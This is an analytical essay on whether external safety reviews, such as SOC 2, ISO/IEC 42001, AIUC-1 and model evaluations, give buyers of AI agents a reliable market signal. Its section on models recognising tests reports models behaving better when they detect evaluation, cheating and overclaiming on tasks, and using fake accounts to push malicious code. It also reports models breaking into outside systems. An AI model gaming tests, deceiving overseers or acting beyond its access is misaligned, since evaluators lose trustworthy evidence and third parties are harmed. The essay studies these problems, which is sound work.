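# Whether external safety review works as a market signal for AI vendors

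## The kinds of external review an AI vendor can submit to

External safety review is any examination of an AI vendor's systems or practices by an outside body, such as an accounting firm, a certification company, a research group or a government agency. Vendors submit to it partly because they hope buyers will treat it as evidence that the product is safe. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on what the reviewers do. Some read a company's policies and interview its staff, while others spend weeks trying to make its software behave unsafely. The resulting badges can look similar on a sales page.

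Suppose a hospital group wants an AI agent (software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own) to handle patients' billing questions. Two vendors offer one. Both give good demonstrations and promise that the agent will not leak records or issue refunds it shouldn't. The hospital group cannot read either vendor's code or see how the underlying model was trained, and it can try only a few of the tricks an attacker might use. After a year, it will know how often the agent annoyed patients but may still not know whether the agent was safe.

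The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in a 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". Suppose the hospital would pay $100,000 a year for an agent from a careful vendor and $50,000 for one from a careless vendor. The careful vendor's costs are $80,000 because it does more testing, and the careless vendor's are $40,000. If the hospital cannot tell them apart and thinks each is equally likely, it will pay at most the average, $75,000, and the careful vendor loses money. The careful vendor can cover its costs only if buyers believe that at least 60% of vendors are careful. Otherwise it leaves the market or cuts its testing. Buyers then come to expect only careless vendors, and the price falls to $50,000 or less, even though the hospital and the careful vendor would both have gained from a deal at $90,000. Akerlof noted that markets develop institutions to counter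 this problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. External review is another.

A used car shows its faults in time, but much of an AI product's safety is hard to judge even after using it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, where the patient recovers and never learns whether the operation was necessary. Suppose a careless vendor's agent has a 5% chance of a serious data leak each year and a careful vendor's has a 1% chance. A buyer who initially thinks the vendor is equally likely to be careless or careful should, after a year without a leak, still put the chance that it is careless at about 49%. Leaks can also go unnoticed, and the vendor may replace the model halfway through the year, so part of the year's record may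 be for a model no longer in use. Daily use does reveal some kinds of quality, such as how often the agent gets a bill wrong, but mostly not rare or hidden failures.

An outside reviewer can look where the buyer can't. The reviews open to an AI vendor begin with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's internal controls, and two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for individual AI agents. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and some governments, test the large general-purpose models on which most AI products run. In rough order of how close the reviewer gets to the AI itself, they compare as follows:

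| Review | Who pays | What the reviewer examines | Access | Who sees the result | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Vendor | Design of controls on one date | Documents, staff | Customers and prospects, usually in confidence | A snapshot |
| SOC 2 Type II | Vendor | Working of controls over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Documents, staff, samples of records | Same as Type I | Past period only; buyers usually expect a new report each year |
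| ISO/IEC 27001 | Vendor | Management of information security | Documents, staff, site visits | Certificate is public; audit report stays with the vendor | 3 years, with yearly checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Vendor | Management of AI | Same as ISO/IEC 27001 | Same as ISO/IEC 27001 | 3 years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | Vendor | One agent and the controls around it | Code, settings, logs, attacks on the agent | Public mark; vendor shares the report | 12 months, with quarterly tests |
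| Frontier model evaluation | Varies; METR has declined fees | A model's dangerous abilities and behaviour | The model, often before release | Often the public, in part | The version tested |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Mainly national-security risks | The model, often before release | Developer and government; some results public | The version tested |

### SOC 2 and its missing AI criteria

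SOC 2 is an attestation, an accountant's formal opinion on a company's statements about its own controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and licensed accounting firms do the examining. The report is intended for customers of companies that handle other people's data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The examination can cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the vendor chooses which others to include.

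Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* gives the usual distinction, that a Type I report covers whether controls are "suitably designed" and a Type II report covers whether they "operated effectively". Suppose a company requires managers to cancel a departing employee's passwords within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor confirms that the company has this rule and a workable way of carrying it out. For a Type II report, the auditor samples the employees who left during the period and compares their departure dates with the dates their passwords were cancelled. The type of report should matter a great deal to a buyer, because a company can write a rule in an afternoon without ever following it.

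SOC 2 criteria are general statements of what a company should achieve. The company picks its own controls for achieving them, and the auditor judges whether those controls are good enough. This flexibility lets the same framework serve a payroll firm and a cloud host, but the current criteria contain nothing specific to AI. Two vendors can therefore do quite different work and both receive a clean report, meaning that the auditor has no serious reservations. Suppose the hospital's first vendor tells its auditor that it tests each new version of the agent against malicious instructions and keeps customer records out of model training. The auditor checks that it does both. The second vendor lists controls over office laptops, cloud passwords and backups, and those work too. The hospital receives two clean reports and finds the difference only if somebody reads the long description of controls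 in each.

Despite the lack of AI criteria, auditors can use the general criteria to assess the risks of a model that a vendor's service runs on. The outline of a training webcast, KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, lists data quality, model reliability, bias and explainability among the matters SOC auditors should consider. How thoroughly they examine these matters depends largely on each audit firm's judgment and on what the vendor has promised its customers.

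The AICPA began to change this in October 2026, when it published a draft revision of the criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft has new material on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and firms could adopt them earlier. Buyers will see few reports under the new criteria before 2028 unless many firms adopt them early.

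Even then, the change may be weaker than it sounds. The AI material takes the form of "points of focus", which help the auditor judge whether a company meets a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point; the company and the auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. If that approach carries over, a vendor could still receive a clean report that says little about prompt manipulation, provided the auditor accepted its reasons. The draft would make the omission harder to overlook, because the auditor would see the point listed and need some answer to it.

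A second AICPA draft may matter as much to AI buyers. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026), it concerns how a company describes its information system in a SOC 2 report. That description determines which systems, risks and period the review covers. A vendor that sells an old accounting package and a new AI agent may have a good SOC 2 report that covers only the accounting package.

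### What an ISO certificate certifies

In certification, an outside body finds that a company or product meets a published standard and issues a certificate that the company can display. A SOC 2 attestation is instead an auditor's opinion inside a long and usually confidential report. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes by which a company runs some part of its business. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. It predates the current generation of AI by many years, and a vendor can hold the certificate without the auditor having considered how a model behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the development and use of AI.

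*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide for clients from the certifier LRQA, describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the auditor reviews material including the company's AI policy and objectives and the scope of its management system, and may tour the site. The company gets a report of any problems and can fix them before the second stage, when the auditor checks whether it follows its own system in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, from the industry nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, says each yearly check takes a third as long as the original audit, or about two to five days and sometimes longer. Auditors use that time to review documents and meet the people responsible for the system and its controls.

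Accreditation is the approval of a certifier by a body that checks its competence and independence. Most countries have a national accreditor. BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers of AI management systems, with rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' technical competence (ISO, 2025). Another ISO standard forbids certifiers from selling consultancy on the management systems they certify.

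An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks that a company manages AI by a defined system. It does not test the AI itself, so a certified company can still sell a model that behaves badly. Suppose the hospital's second vendor requires a safety test and a senior manager's signature before any agent goes on sale. The test finds that one malicious message in twenty gets the agent to reveal another patient's balance. The manager reads the result, records the risk as acceptable and signs. An auditor may still find the system in good order, because the company identified the risk, measured it, and had the right person accept it. The standard calls for companies to verify their AI systems, so the auditor may well see the test results. But the company decides what counts as a pass, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate at which an agent may leak data.

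Conversely, a small company with careful engineers and hardly any paperwork might sell a very robust agent and still fail the audit.

There is still a reasonable case for reviewing the vendor's process. AI vendors change their products constantly, sometimes by replacing the underlying model, so a test of last month's version is little evidence about this month's. A working procedure for testing each change, with staff assigned to carry it out, gives some assurance about future versions, which a product test can't. The hospital would want both kinds of evidence, to learn whether the agent leaks records today and whether anyone at the vendor would notice if it started to.

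### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is an attempt to include a product test in a certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025 for vendors of AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The security executive Lenny Zeltser describes its structure, with some scepticism, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Most of the other detailed accounts come from firms that audit against the standard or hold the certificate, which have an interest in its success.

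*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes a review process that takes about four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. After the vendor decides which agents are in scope, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and technical safeguards, and help close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with prompt injections (instructions hidden in a message or web page for the agent to obey) and tests it for invented facts, data leaks, harmful outputs and misuse of the tools it controls. The process ends with a full audit of the evidence.

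AIUC-1 has an unusual division of labour. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, as Schellman announced when it joined the scheme. The tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Sensiba, another auditor, says the audit firm must also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which is far more than an ISO auditor would ordinarily ask for. BSI describes its own part more modestly, as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. So AIUC-1 is partly a process audit, and how much it relies on testing varies by control. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that vendors have third parties test the agent for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months, and others that they set up an alert system for risky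 outputs or a channel for user feedback. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some of the controls.

AIUC-1's clearest advantage over the older reviews is more frequent testing. A certificate lasts 12 months, but according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, it stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. That is a large improvement on a yearly review for a product whose model may change several times a year. Zeltser points out, however, that the certificate reflects the annual audit, and recommends that buyers request the evidence from the latest quarterly test.

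Scope is as much a problem here as in SOC 2. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. Sigman writes that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, which would make sense for a company that wants to find its own problems. A company that mainly wants the certification mark has reason to begin with the least risky, and both would display the same mark. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified vendors add the mark to their entries in its public registry of cloud providers, but a buyer who reads only the entry will not learn much about scope.

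AIUC's position is also quite different from an ISO certifier's. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to vendors whose agents pass. The rule against consultancy would stop an ISO certifier from both fixing a client's management system and certifying it. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, since AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. That is a serious argument, but it applies only to losses the insurance covers.

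### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. It combines the accountants' examination with the agent standard, and a November headline in the AICPA's magazine called it "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1". The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

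The combination makes sense in principle. SOC 2 covers the company's general controls, including who can access customer data and how the company changes its software, but leaves out most of what is specific to agents. AIUC-1 adds test attacks on the agent and quarterly retests. The launch would also come most of a year before the revised SOC 2 criteria apply, so a vendor that wants to show something about its AI through an accountant would not have to wait for them. AIUC, a young company whose standard has so far rested on its own authority, gains the backing of a profession whose members can lose their licences.

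That backing doesn't make clear who checks AIUC's technical tests, and accountants may not be equipped to do it. Two reviews of the same vendor may also cover different products. If the hospital's vendor has a SOC 2 report on its cloud platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for its scheduling agent, the certificate may not cover its billing agent. A buyer would need to compare the two statements of scope line by line, both with each other and with the contract.

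### Tests of the underlying model

Most vendors of AI agents build on a model from a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI rather than training their own, and the most thorough reviews are of those models. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks a model can complete without human help, because a model that can work alone for days could do more damage if it went wrong or someone misused it. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them, for instance by hiding a goal or underperforming on purpose.

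These groups run experiments and report their findings, often in the document the developer publishes alongside a new model. They award no certificate and have no pass mark. The developer decides how much access to give. Evaluators commonly work through the same kind of interface as paying customers, a few weeks before release, though they sometimes also see the model's private reasoning or get a version without its usual safeguards. A few developers have begun to host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. METR has declined payment for its evaluations but accepted free use of models and computing credits. Declining payment removes one reason to please the developer, but METR still depends on the developer for access.

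Governments do similar work at public expense. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models under voluntary agreements with developers, mainly to see whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Officials can use classified information that private evaluators lack, but because it is classified, they publish only part of what they learn.

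These in-depth tests have limited bearing on the hospital's choice. They mostly cover third-party harm, which is damage to people outside the sale, such as the victims of a misused model. The hospital worries first about buyer-borne harm, such as leaked records, wrong refunds or an agent that obeys a stranger. The two overlap, since a model that deceives its overseers is also bad for customers. But an agent's resistance to a malicious message also depends on what the vendor has built around the model, including the instructions, the filters and the list of things the agent may do without asking. A test of the model alone does not cover these. If both vendors built on the same model, as they may well have, even a flawless evaluation of it gives the hospital no reason to prefer one over the other.

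## When passing a review tells buyers something

A safety review helps the hospital choose between its two vendors only if the careful vendor finds it easier to pass. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in a 1973 paper, "Job Market Signaling", for employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. In Spence's main example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker 1, and education costs the able worker half as much in money and effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with a certain degree and 1 to those without it, so the degree raises either worker's pay by 1. If the degree costs the less able worker 1.5, it costs the able worker 0.75. Only the able worker gets one, so employers are right to pay more for it, even if the course taught nothing useful.

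A signal here is a visible action that informs buyers because it is cheaper or more rewarding for better sellers. In what economists call a separating outcome, only the better sellers take the action, so buyers can identify them. In a pooling outcome, good and bad sellers act alike, so buyers learn nothing from the action. For example, both workers would get the degree if it cost each of them 0.75, and neither would if it cost each of them 1.5.

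Vendors have other ways to persuade a buyer. Advertising is the weakest, since a careless vendor can call its agent secure for the same price as a careful one. A long-established brand may be better evidence, because a vendor that has spent heavily on its name has more to lose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, leaves open whether brands work this way or just help customers remember good experiences. Either way, customers have to notice bad quality before they can punish it, and many AI safety failures stay hidden.

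A warranty can also be a signal, and it doesn't require a reviewer. At the yearly leak rates assumed earlier, 5% and 1%, a promise to pay $1 million after a leak costs the careless vendor an average of $50,000 a year and the careful one $10,000. But the warranty works only if the hospital can discover the leak and prove where it came from, and the vendor has $1 million to pay. Dranove and Jin observe that sellers offer warranties on cars and televisions but rarely on professional services, whose quality is hard for customers to judge even afterwards.

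In screening, the buyer sets the test. The hospital might send both vendors a questionnaire, run its own attacks on their agents or require a trial period. Every buyer that does this repeats the work, whereas one outside review can serve them all. Screening and outside review overlap when a hospital considers only vendors with a SOC 2 report, because it is using somebody else's review as its screen.

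Dranove and Jin also point out that third-party disclosure puts sellers on a common scale, so buyers can compare them. SOC 2 does this badly because each vendor picks its own controls. Dranove and Jin contrast disclosure with licensing, which is based on inputs such as training and staffing rather than the quality of the output. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to a licence in that respect.

### Five premises

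The commercial case for review requires more than Spence's condition. For a pass to earn a safer vendor a better price, five things have to be true:

1. Buyers care about the harm that the review covers.
2. Buyers see the result and understand it.
3. Safer vendors pass more often, or more cheaply, than less safe ones.
4. The reviewer reports what it finds.
5. Buyers pay less for a product that has no review.

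None of these premises has to hold perfectly. A few buyers who read the report carefully may be enough to give a vendor some reward for passing. But weaknesses in the premises multiply, and a numerical example makes the size of the effect easier to see.

### A worked example

Suppose that 40% of billing-agent vendors are safe and 60% are unsafe, and that each vendor knows which it is. Buyers will pay $100,000 a year for a safe agent and $40,000 for an unsafe one. Without any review, they pay every vendor the average, 0.4 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $40,000 = $64,000.

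Now vendors can apply for an external safety review. A safe vendor that applies passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each vendor can apply once, and failures stay secret, so a buyer sees either a pass or nothing.

Suppose that only safe vendors apply. Every vendor with a pass is then safe, so buyers pay these vendors 100. The vendors without a pass are the unsafe ones, who make up 60% of the market, and the safe ones that failed, who make up 4%. Only 4/64, or 6.25%, of this group are safe, so buyers pay them 40 + 0.0625 × 60 = 43.75.

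The separating outcome holds if neither type of vendor would gain by changing its choice at those prices. A pass adds 100 − 43.75 = 56.25 to the price, so applying is worth an average of 0.9 × 56.25 = 50.6 to a safe vendor and 0.3 × 56.25 = 16.9 to an unsafe one. If the review costs between 16.9 and 50.6, counting staff time as well as the fee, safe vendors apply and unsafe ones don't.

Next, suppose that the test is weaker and unsafe vendors pass with probability 0.8. Applying is now worth 45 to them, so the range of fees that separates them from safe vendors shrinks to between 45 and 50.6. If they passed with probability 0.9, no fee would separate the two. Raising the fee above 50.6 wouldn't help, because safe vendors would stop applying too. The certificate works as a signal because safe vendors are more likely to pass, not because it is expensive.

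The same arithmetic shows what happens when other premises weaken:

| What changes | Review must cost more than | Review must cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first case above) | 16.9 | 50.6 |
| Unsafe vendors pass with probability 0.8 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| Half of buyers ignore the result and pay everyone 64 | 8.4 | 25.3 |
| Buyers still pay 64 when they see no pass | 10.8 | 32.4 |

A lenient reviewer, or a rule that lets vendors try again until they pass, has the same effect as a weak test. Inattentive buyers instead lower both limits without changing the ratio between them, so a review that costs 30 would attract safe vendors in the first case and nobody in the third. The last row describes buyers who don't treat a vendor's silence as bad news. They overpay for vendors without a pass, who are worth only 43.75 on average when the safe ones apply, and this removes much of the reason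 to apply.

Even when a weak test separates safe vendors from unsafe ones, it may leave the safe ones worse off than if there were no reviews. A safe vendor earned 64 before reviews were offered. With the stronger test and a cost of 20, it keeps 74.4 on average. The weaker test has to cost more than 45 to separate vendors, which leaves a safe vendor with less than 49.4. The vendor still applies for review because it would get 43.75 without a pass.

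Whether a vendor profits from making its agent safe also depends on the strength of the test. Without reviews, safe and unsafe vendors both earn 64. With the stronger test at a cost of 20, a safe vendor ends up 30.6 ahead of an unsafe one, so a vendor would spend 25 a year on making its agent safe. Under the weaker test the advantage is at most 5.6, so the vendor would not spend the 25.

These figures are for a vendor with one customer. A real vendor can show the same review to every customer, so if a review costs $100,000 and the vendor has twenty customers, the cost is only 5 per customer. At that price unsafe vendors apply too, so buyers learn nothing from the fact that a vendor applied, but they can still learn from whether it passed. With the stronger test, two-thirds of the vendors that pass are safe, and a product sells for 80 with a pass and 45.2 without one. With the weaker test,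 43% of the vendors that pass are safe, barely more than the 40% in the whole market, and a product with a pass sells for 65.7. This version is probably more realistic for successful AI vendors, and in it what buyers learn from a review depends almost entirely on how often safe and unsafe vendors pass.

Safer vendors could also spend less on an audit. A vendor that already tests each release has the records an auditor will request, while a careless one has to create them. Suppose preparing for an audit costs the first vendor 20 and the second 70, and everyone who prepares will pass. The price gap is then 60, and only the first vendor applies. If the careless vendor could pass only by setting up a real testing programme, it either stays out or becomes safer, and the hospital is content with either outcome. But if templates and a consultant can produce the same records for 25, the cost difference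 mostly disappears.

Even safe vendors may have reason not to lobby for stronger tests. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) set up laboratory markets in which two sellers knew the quality of their own products, could pay for certification and could hide the result. Sellers earned more when the certifier made errors than when it was always accurate. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100. When accurate certificates show that two sellers are equally good, the sellers undercut each other until neither makes much money. Errors make one of them look better by chance, which reduces the price competition.

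Shapiro and Vu's theory predicts this result only for buyers who feel a loss when quality falls short of what they expected. With buyers who judge by average quality, accurate certification always earns sellers more. Still, two vendors whose agents run on the same underlying model are likely to be close in quality, as in the experiment where errors were most profitable for sellers. These vendors might be quite comfortable with a review that cannot distinguish between them.

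### AI models that recognise a test

A product test is useful only if the product behaves the same way in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars became notorious in 2015 because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The company's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn similar behavior in training without anybody intending it.

Current models often recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had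 gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, so the 96% figure doesn't by itself discredit a test. Anthropic has tried to measure how often behaviour changes by using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from its own automated audits. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped some concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, readers know that the results are off but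 cannot correct them.

One small experiment measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that its task is a test. It used Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

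Suppose the reviewer runs the task ten times and fails any agent that takes the shortcut even once. An agent that takes it in 34% of runs would pass about 2% of the time. If the same agent took it in only 7% of runs during the review, it would pass about 48% of the time, though it would be no safer and would behave the same at work. In the worked example, this moves the review from a strong test towards a weak one, because unsafe vendors pass more often while safe vendors, who already pass nine times in ten, have little room to improve.

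The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Other results in the same post are consistent with them. On tests built around obvious temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. A buyer who saw only the results of the temptation tests would have confidently ranked Fable 5.2 as more honest, perhaps wrongly.

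Experts with full access disagree about such cases too. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to push an outside programmer to accept harmful code. Neither AISI nor Anthropic found another model as aggressive in their comparisons, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. A hospital's purchasing department has little chance of working out which explanation is right if the developer and a government institute cannot agree.

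When models can recognise tests, a failed review is more reliable evidence than a passed one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's test in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would hurt real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, since a model that misjudges what is real in a test can make the same mistake in real use. But in commercial reviews, vendors publish passes and keep failures to themselves, so buyers see only the results that test recognition makes less reliable.

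These studies examined models, not certified products, so it is uncertain how far this affects a certificate for a billing agent. An agent built on Fable 5.2 may well refuse a hidden instruction in a staged attack because the attack looks staged. Being tested is less likely to make it add up bills more accurately. Reviewers can also read logs of the agent's real work, as AIUC-1's auditors are supposed to do, and this check doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes, which is some reason to take the problem seriously.

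### Who bears the harm

Even if a reviewer runs excellent tests and every buyer reads the results, buyers will pay for a pass only if it assures them of something they want. The hospital has an obvious reason to pay for protection from harm it would bear itself, such as wrong refunds, but little reason, beyond conscience, to pay for protection from harm to third parties, such as when a stranger uses the same model to write malicious software.

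In the worked example, buyers pay 60 more for a safe agent because it saves them damage worth 60. Suppose instead that an unsafe agent does the same total damage but only 5 of it falls on the buyer. Buyers will pay 100 for a safe agent and 95 for an unsafe one. With the stronger test, a pass adds only 4.7 to the price, and safe vendors will apply only if the review costs less than 4.2, or $4,200, per customer. That limit is less than a tenth of the one in the worked example, even though the reviewer is just as good and the total damage is the same.

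Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes damage of this kind. In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to it. The intrusions harmed the systems' owners but not, for example, a hospital that used Claude for billing questions. The hospital's security staff might still reasonably take them as a warning about what the model can do with more access than anyone intended.

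Whether a harm falls on the buyer or only on third parties depends partly on the law. A leak of medical records hurts patients, who are not the buyer, but privacy law and lawsuits make the hospital pay for much of the damage, which is why it cares so much about leaks. If courts or legislatures made buyers pay for other third-party harms, buyers could have a similar reason to care about those, and insurance would give them another reason to ask for evidence. Some buyers also worry about their reputations or would rather not do business with a reckless company. Still, there is no reason to expect these motives to make buyers account for the full harm to third parties.

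The reviews that buyers have most reason to pay for, such as SOC 2, examine the AI much less closely than tests of the underlying models do. Those tests mainly concern harm to third parties. Sales pressure alone is therefore a poor basis for reviews that protect people other than buyers, even if it works well for refunds and records.

### Reputation and paid grading in the card market

Instead of paying a reviewer, safer vendors can make the claim themselves and rely on their reputation. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied this choice in eBay sales of Pokémon cards, a market with far better data than AI has. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which buyers cannot check from a listing. Sellers can pay a grading company to inspect the card, describe its condition themselves for free, or make no claim.

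The study covers 960,029 listings from 60,386 sellers in the second half of 2025. Sellers used paid grading in 4% of listings and their own grading in 33%, and made no claim in the rest. Paid grading was most common for valuable cards from sellers with weak reputations. Sellers' own grading was most common for cheap cards from sellers with strong reputations. Relative to the usual market price, sellers with better reputations got higher prices for cards they had graded themselves and slightly lower prices for cards with a paid grade. Kido and Ohtsubo interpret the lower prices as well-known sellers choosing to sell faster at thinner margins.

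They explain the pattern with a signalling model much like the worked example. A good item is worth V to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and 30% of items are good, so a seller who makes no claim receives 0.3V. A seller who falsely describes a bad item as good could receive V, but bad feedback then costs the seller future income. In the model's baseline, that loss is half the seller's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. Lying is unprofitable if V minus the loss is below 0.3V, which means V must be less than 0.71 times the seller's reputation. A seller with a perfect reputation can therefore make believable free claims about items worth up to 0.71. With a reputation of 0.2, the limit is 0.14.

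Above the limit, some sellers of bad items lie, and buyers discount every free claim. Paid grading costs 0.2 and, by assumption, only good items can pass. A good seller with no reputation will pay for grading once the item is worth more than 0.29, or about 1.4 times the fee. One with a perfect reputation will pay only when the item is worth more than 1, or five times the fee. Reputation can therefore back small claims, but larger ones need certification.

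The model also predicts that newcomers can fail to build a reputation, because buyers distrust their uncertified claims and so they gain little from being honest. Certification lets them sell good items on the certifier's authority until their own reputation is strong enough. These predictions are untested, because the data do not track sellers over time. The data also do not show how much paid grading raises a card's price, since the study compares each graded card with the market price for cards of the same grade.

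The assumption that bad items never pass is the one that fits AI vendors least. In the worked example, it would set the unsafe vendors' pass rate to zero, and almost any fee would then separate safe vendors from unsafe ones. No AI review comes close to failing every unsafe vendor. An AI agent may also change the week after its review, while a card stays the same after grading. For both reasons, AI buyers can expect to learn less from certificates than card collectors do.

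Reputation is also a weaker check on AI vendors than on card sellers. A collector who receives a creased card knows at once that the seller lied and can write a bad review the same day. A hospital may never learn that its agent leaked a record, so a false claim of safety puts much less of the vendor's reputation at risk, and the vendor's own word is less believable. Under the model, honest vendors would therefore want an outside reviewer in more sales, if a good one were available. But the reviewer's job is also harder when quality is hard to see.

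The model's prediction about who will seek review seems more likely than its numbers to apply to AI vendors. It predicts that young companies selling to hospitals and banks will be the most eager, because they have little reputation and large contracts at stake, while famous vendors will mostly rely on their reputations. If famous vendors seek certificates just as eagerly, a likely explanation is that their customers' purchasing rules require one from every vendor. In that case, buyers can learn little from a certificate about which vendor is safer.

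## What buyers infer from a vendor with no review

In the worked example, vendors without a pass earned less because buyers suspected them of being unsafe. The fifth premise of the commercial case for review is that buyers have this suspicion. In theory, if buyers are suspicious enough, even vendors with mediocre results will submit to review to avoid being mistaken for worse ones.

### How silence unravels

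Suppose billing agents' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each vendor knows its own score. A hospital will pay $1,000 a year for each point it expects an agent to have, and a reviewer will confirm any vendor's score for free. If no vendor uses the reviewer, the hospital expects every agent to have the average score of 50 and pays $50,000 a year for it. Vendors with scores above 50 can then charge more by disclosing them. Once they do, the average among the silent vendors falls to 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. The silent average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a vendor with a score of zero has no reason to disclose.

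*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the result doesn't depend on competition between sellers. In its example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples and cannot lie about the number inside. If a label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer infers that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. A box without a label is presumably empty. By the same reasoning, if an AI vendor advertises a SOC 2 report without saying which products it covers, a buyer should assume that it doesn't cover the new agent.

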